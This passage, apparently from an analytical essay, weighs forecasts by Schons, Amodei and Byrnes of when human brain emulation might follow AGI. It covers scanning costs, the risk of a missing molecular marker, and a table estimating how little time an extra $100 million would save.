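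Schons's and Amodei's forecasts may differ partly because they predict different things. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, and considers copying one person's memories and personality a further, more speculative step. His forecast therefore leaves out much of what makes uploading hard. Amodei also mentions "societal challenges" but doesn't list them. One is surely that the scan would kill the volunteer. Amodei notes that regulators approve a treatment faster when it clearly works, but there is no accepted test for whether an emulation is the right person.

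Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. If that AI arrived at the start of 2028, his decade would last until 2038. An emulation in the late 2040s would fit his view but come about 20 years after AGI, far later than the memo's schedule suggests.

Byrnes's forecast of a near tie is the hardest of these to apply today, because neither of its assumptions looks likely to hold. If AGI comes from language models, its arrival is much weaker evidence of how soon emulation will follow. The memo's schedule requires only an AI that can do the research, but it allows as little as three months for a large part of the neuroscience that Byrnes expected to be finished already.

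### A head start before AGI

If a usable human scan already existed when AGI arrived, the last step of the memo's schedule would be unnecessary, and the remaining work would take 5 to 16 months instead of 7 to 20. Byrnes had a much larger benefit in mind, because he regarded mapping the brain as the slow and expensive part.

Funding accounts for most of the difference. A team with around $10 billion could buy enough microscopes to finish the scan within months. A team with about $1 billion could buy a few thousand and run them until they wore out, which the memo estimates would take three to five years. An existing scan would save the poorer team years, so in that case Byrnes would be right about its importance.

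An early scan is also more likely to lack a marker that the emulation needs, because researchers would have to choose their stains before anyone knew which molecules matter. Suppose this raised the chance of an unrecoverable missing marker from 10 to 40 percent, and each such case added 12 months. The average delay would then rise by 3.6 months, slightly more than the three months the early scan saved. A well-preserved, unsliced brain avoids this risk, provided the fixative has kept the right molecules.

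The memo's author thinks it very unlikely that anyone will scan a human brain before AGI. Even scanning a whole mouse brain is some way off. Schons reports that a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033.

The memo also estimates how much time a donor could save by giving an extra $100 million to emulation research now. It starts with a guess at how much the whole field's work before AGI would shorten the schedule, then credits the donor with a share of that saving in proportion to spending.

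| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation by then | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by the extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The best result is about nine days. If AGI comes soon, the field has little time to use the money, because fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation and new laboratories take years to set up. If AGI comes late, other donors will have paid for most of the progress. The memo also predicts that AI will redo most of the early work better. Learning the update rules is the slowest step on the schedule, and almost nobody is working on it yet. A finished mouse connectome might lack the right molecules.

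These estimates depend heavily on the guesses in the third column, which assume that the project mostly goes to plan. If a poorly understood circuit could add three years, research that explained it beforehand could save far more than nine days. But the donor would have to pick the right circuit out of hundreds.

The safest early investments are probably those that need years to produce results, however clever the researchers are. One example is preserving animal brains now and checking every year which molecules can still be stained. Another is testing volunteers' memory, learning and hormone rhythms repeatedly over several years. An AI that arrived in 2028 could analyse those records quickly, but it couldn't collect them from someone who had already died.
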